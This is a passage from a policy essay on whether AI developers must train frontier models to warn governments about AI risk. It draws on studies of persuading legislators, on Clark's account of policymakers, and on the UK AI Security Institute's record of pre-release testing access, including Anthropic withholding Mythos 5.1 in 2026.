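In the closest study, an experiment on AI policy published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails contained a story and others contained expert information. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, but the study measured things like clicks on links, which show only attention.

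Experiments on other subjects have measured whether contacting officials changes what they do. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen members of Michigan's 148-seat legislature about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

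These effects are useful, given that they took only a phone call and a talk. But the mayors were hearing about a cheap policy that would bring in money and that they could adopt themselves. Worried developers want AI policies that are expensive and that powerful companies oppose.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, explained why officials find talk of extinction hard to act on. He imagined a senior policymaker who starts the day thinking about a land war in Europe, inflation and 17 groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a doctorate says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker acts now. Clark thought people who believe this often don't realize how crazy they sound.

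Acting on the warning is hard even for a policymaker who believes it. Staff have to neglect other work to learn about AI, and the experts they consult contradict each other. Export controls anger a large industry. A new testing institute takes people or money from other priorities, while a law uses up political favours and gives opponents something to attack for years. If it all works, the policymaker has prevented a disaster that most people never knew about. The young person who gave the warning then returns to say that these were the minimum steps and the danger has grown.

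If Clark is right, a more alarming model might convince the policymaker that the young person isn't crazy, but it wouldn't free up any staff or win any votes. A testing institute helps with more of the problem, because it employs people whose job is to understand AI, and ministers can ask them which expert to believe.

Persistence can also work. Austin Carson, who runs a non-profit called SeedAI, spent three years pressing the US government to study AI risks in defence. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, he says this effort led to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He did this without building a model, but ChatGPT came out a year after he founded SeedAI, and its release probably made officials easier to persuade.

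### Whose model should a warning use?

People who favour building stronger models can reply that an institute can test only what somebody has built. If every careful developer had stopped at the models of 2024, AISI would have had little to report, since the best of those models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks, and officials might have relaxed when they saw the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that security experts had long expected AI to become a formidable hacking tool, but that governments started scrambling only when Anthropic announced Mythos.

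That reply shows that a warning may need a frontier model, but not that whoever gives the warning has to train it. AISI has never trained a frontier model, yet it produced some of the most useful evidence about Mythos Preview. As long as several companies are building frontier models for their own reasons, a group that wants to alert governments can use one of those. The alerting argument justifies building a new model only if nobody else is building frontier models, or if the companies that build them refuse access.

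A careful company may have a good reason to compete if holding back would leave the frontier to careless developers, but that reason is separate from alerting governments.

AISI's experience shows how often companies refuse access.

| Date | Model | What access AISI had |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | Tested both before release, with its US counterpart |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested it, though Anthropic hadn't released it to the public |
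| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way |

The refusal over Mythos 5.1 was the first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, but later in September the press reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI could again test the latest models. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

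The condition about refusal was partly met in Britain for about six weeks, and for more than one model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in late September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Other countries were affected too, since Anthropic had told AISI that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Training a rival model would still have been a poor remedy, because it takes far longer than six weeks and another American developer would have received the same request from the White House, as OpenAI did. A law requiring companies to submit their models would deal with the problem more directly, at least for governments with power over the developer. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by TNW, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on companies to volunteer.

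An institute without access can also use open-weight models. AISI found in 2026 that the best of these matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Relying on open-weight models would delay a warning by about that long, so a new frontier model could add at most roughly half a year to $g$.

Private groups have less access to restricted models than governments do. Palisade can test any model sold to the public, but a non-profit that Anthropic hadn't invited couldn't have shown legislators Mythos Preview in April. As restricted releases become more common, independent groups may be unable to demonstrate the most alarming models.

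The other condition, that nobody else is at the frontier, came closest to being met in 2020. That summer, only OpenAI had a model like GPT-3, so anyone who wanted to show one to officials had to get it from OpenAI. By the end of 2021, at least half a dozen developers had one.
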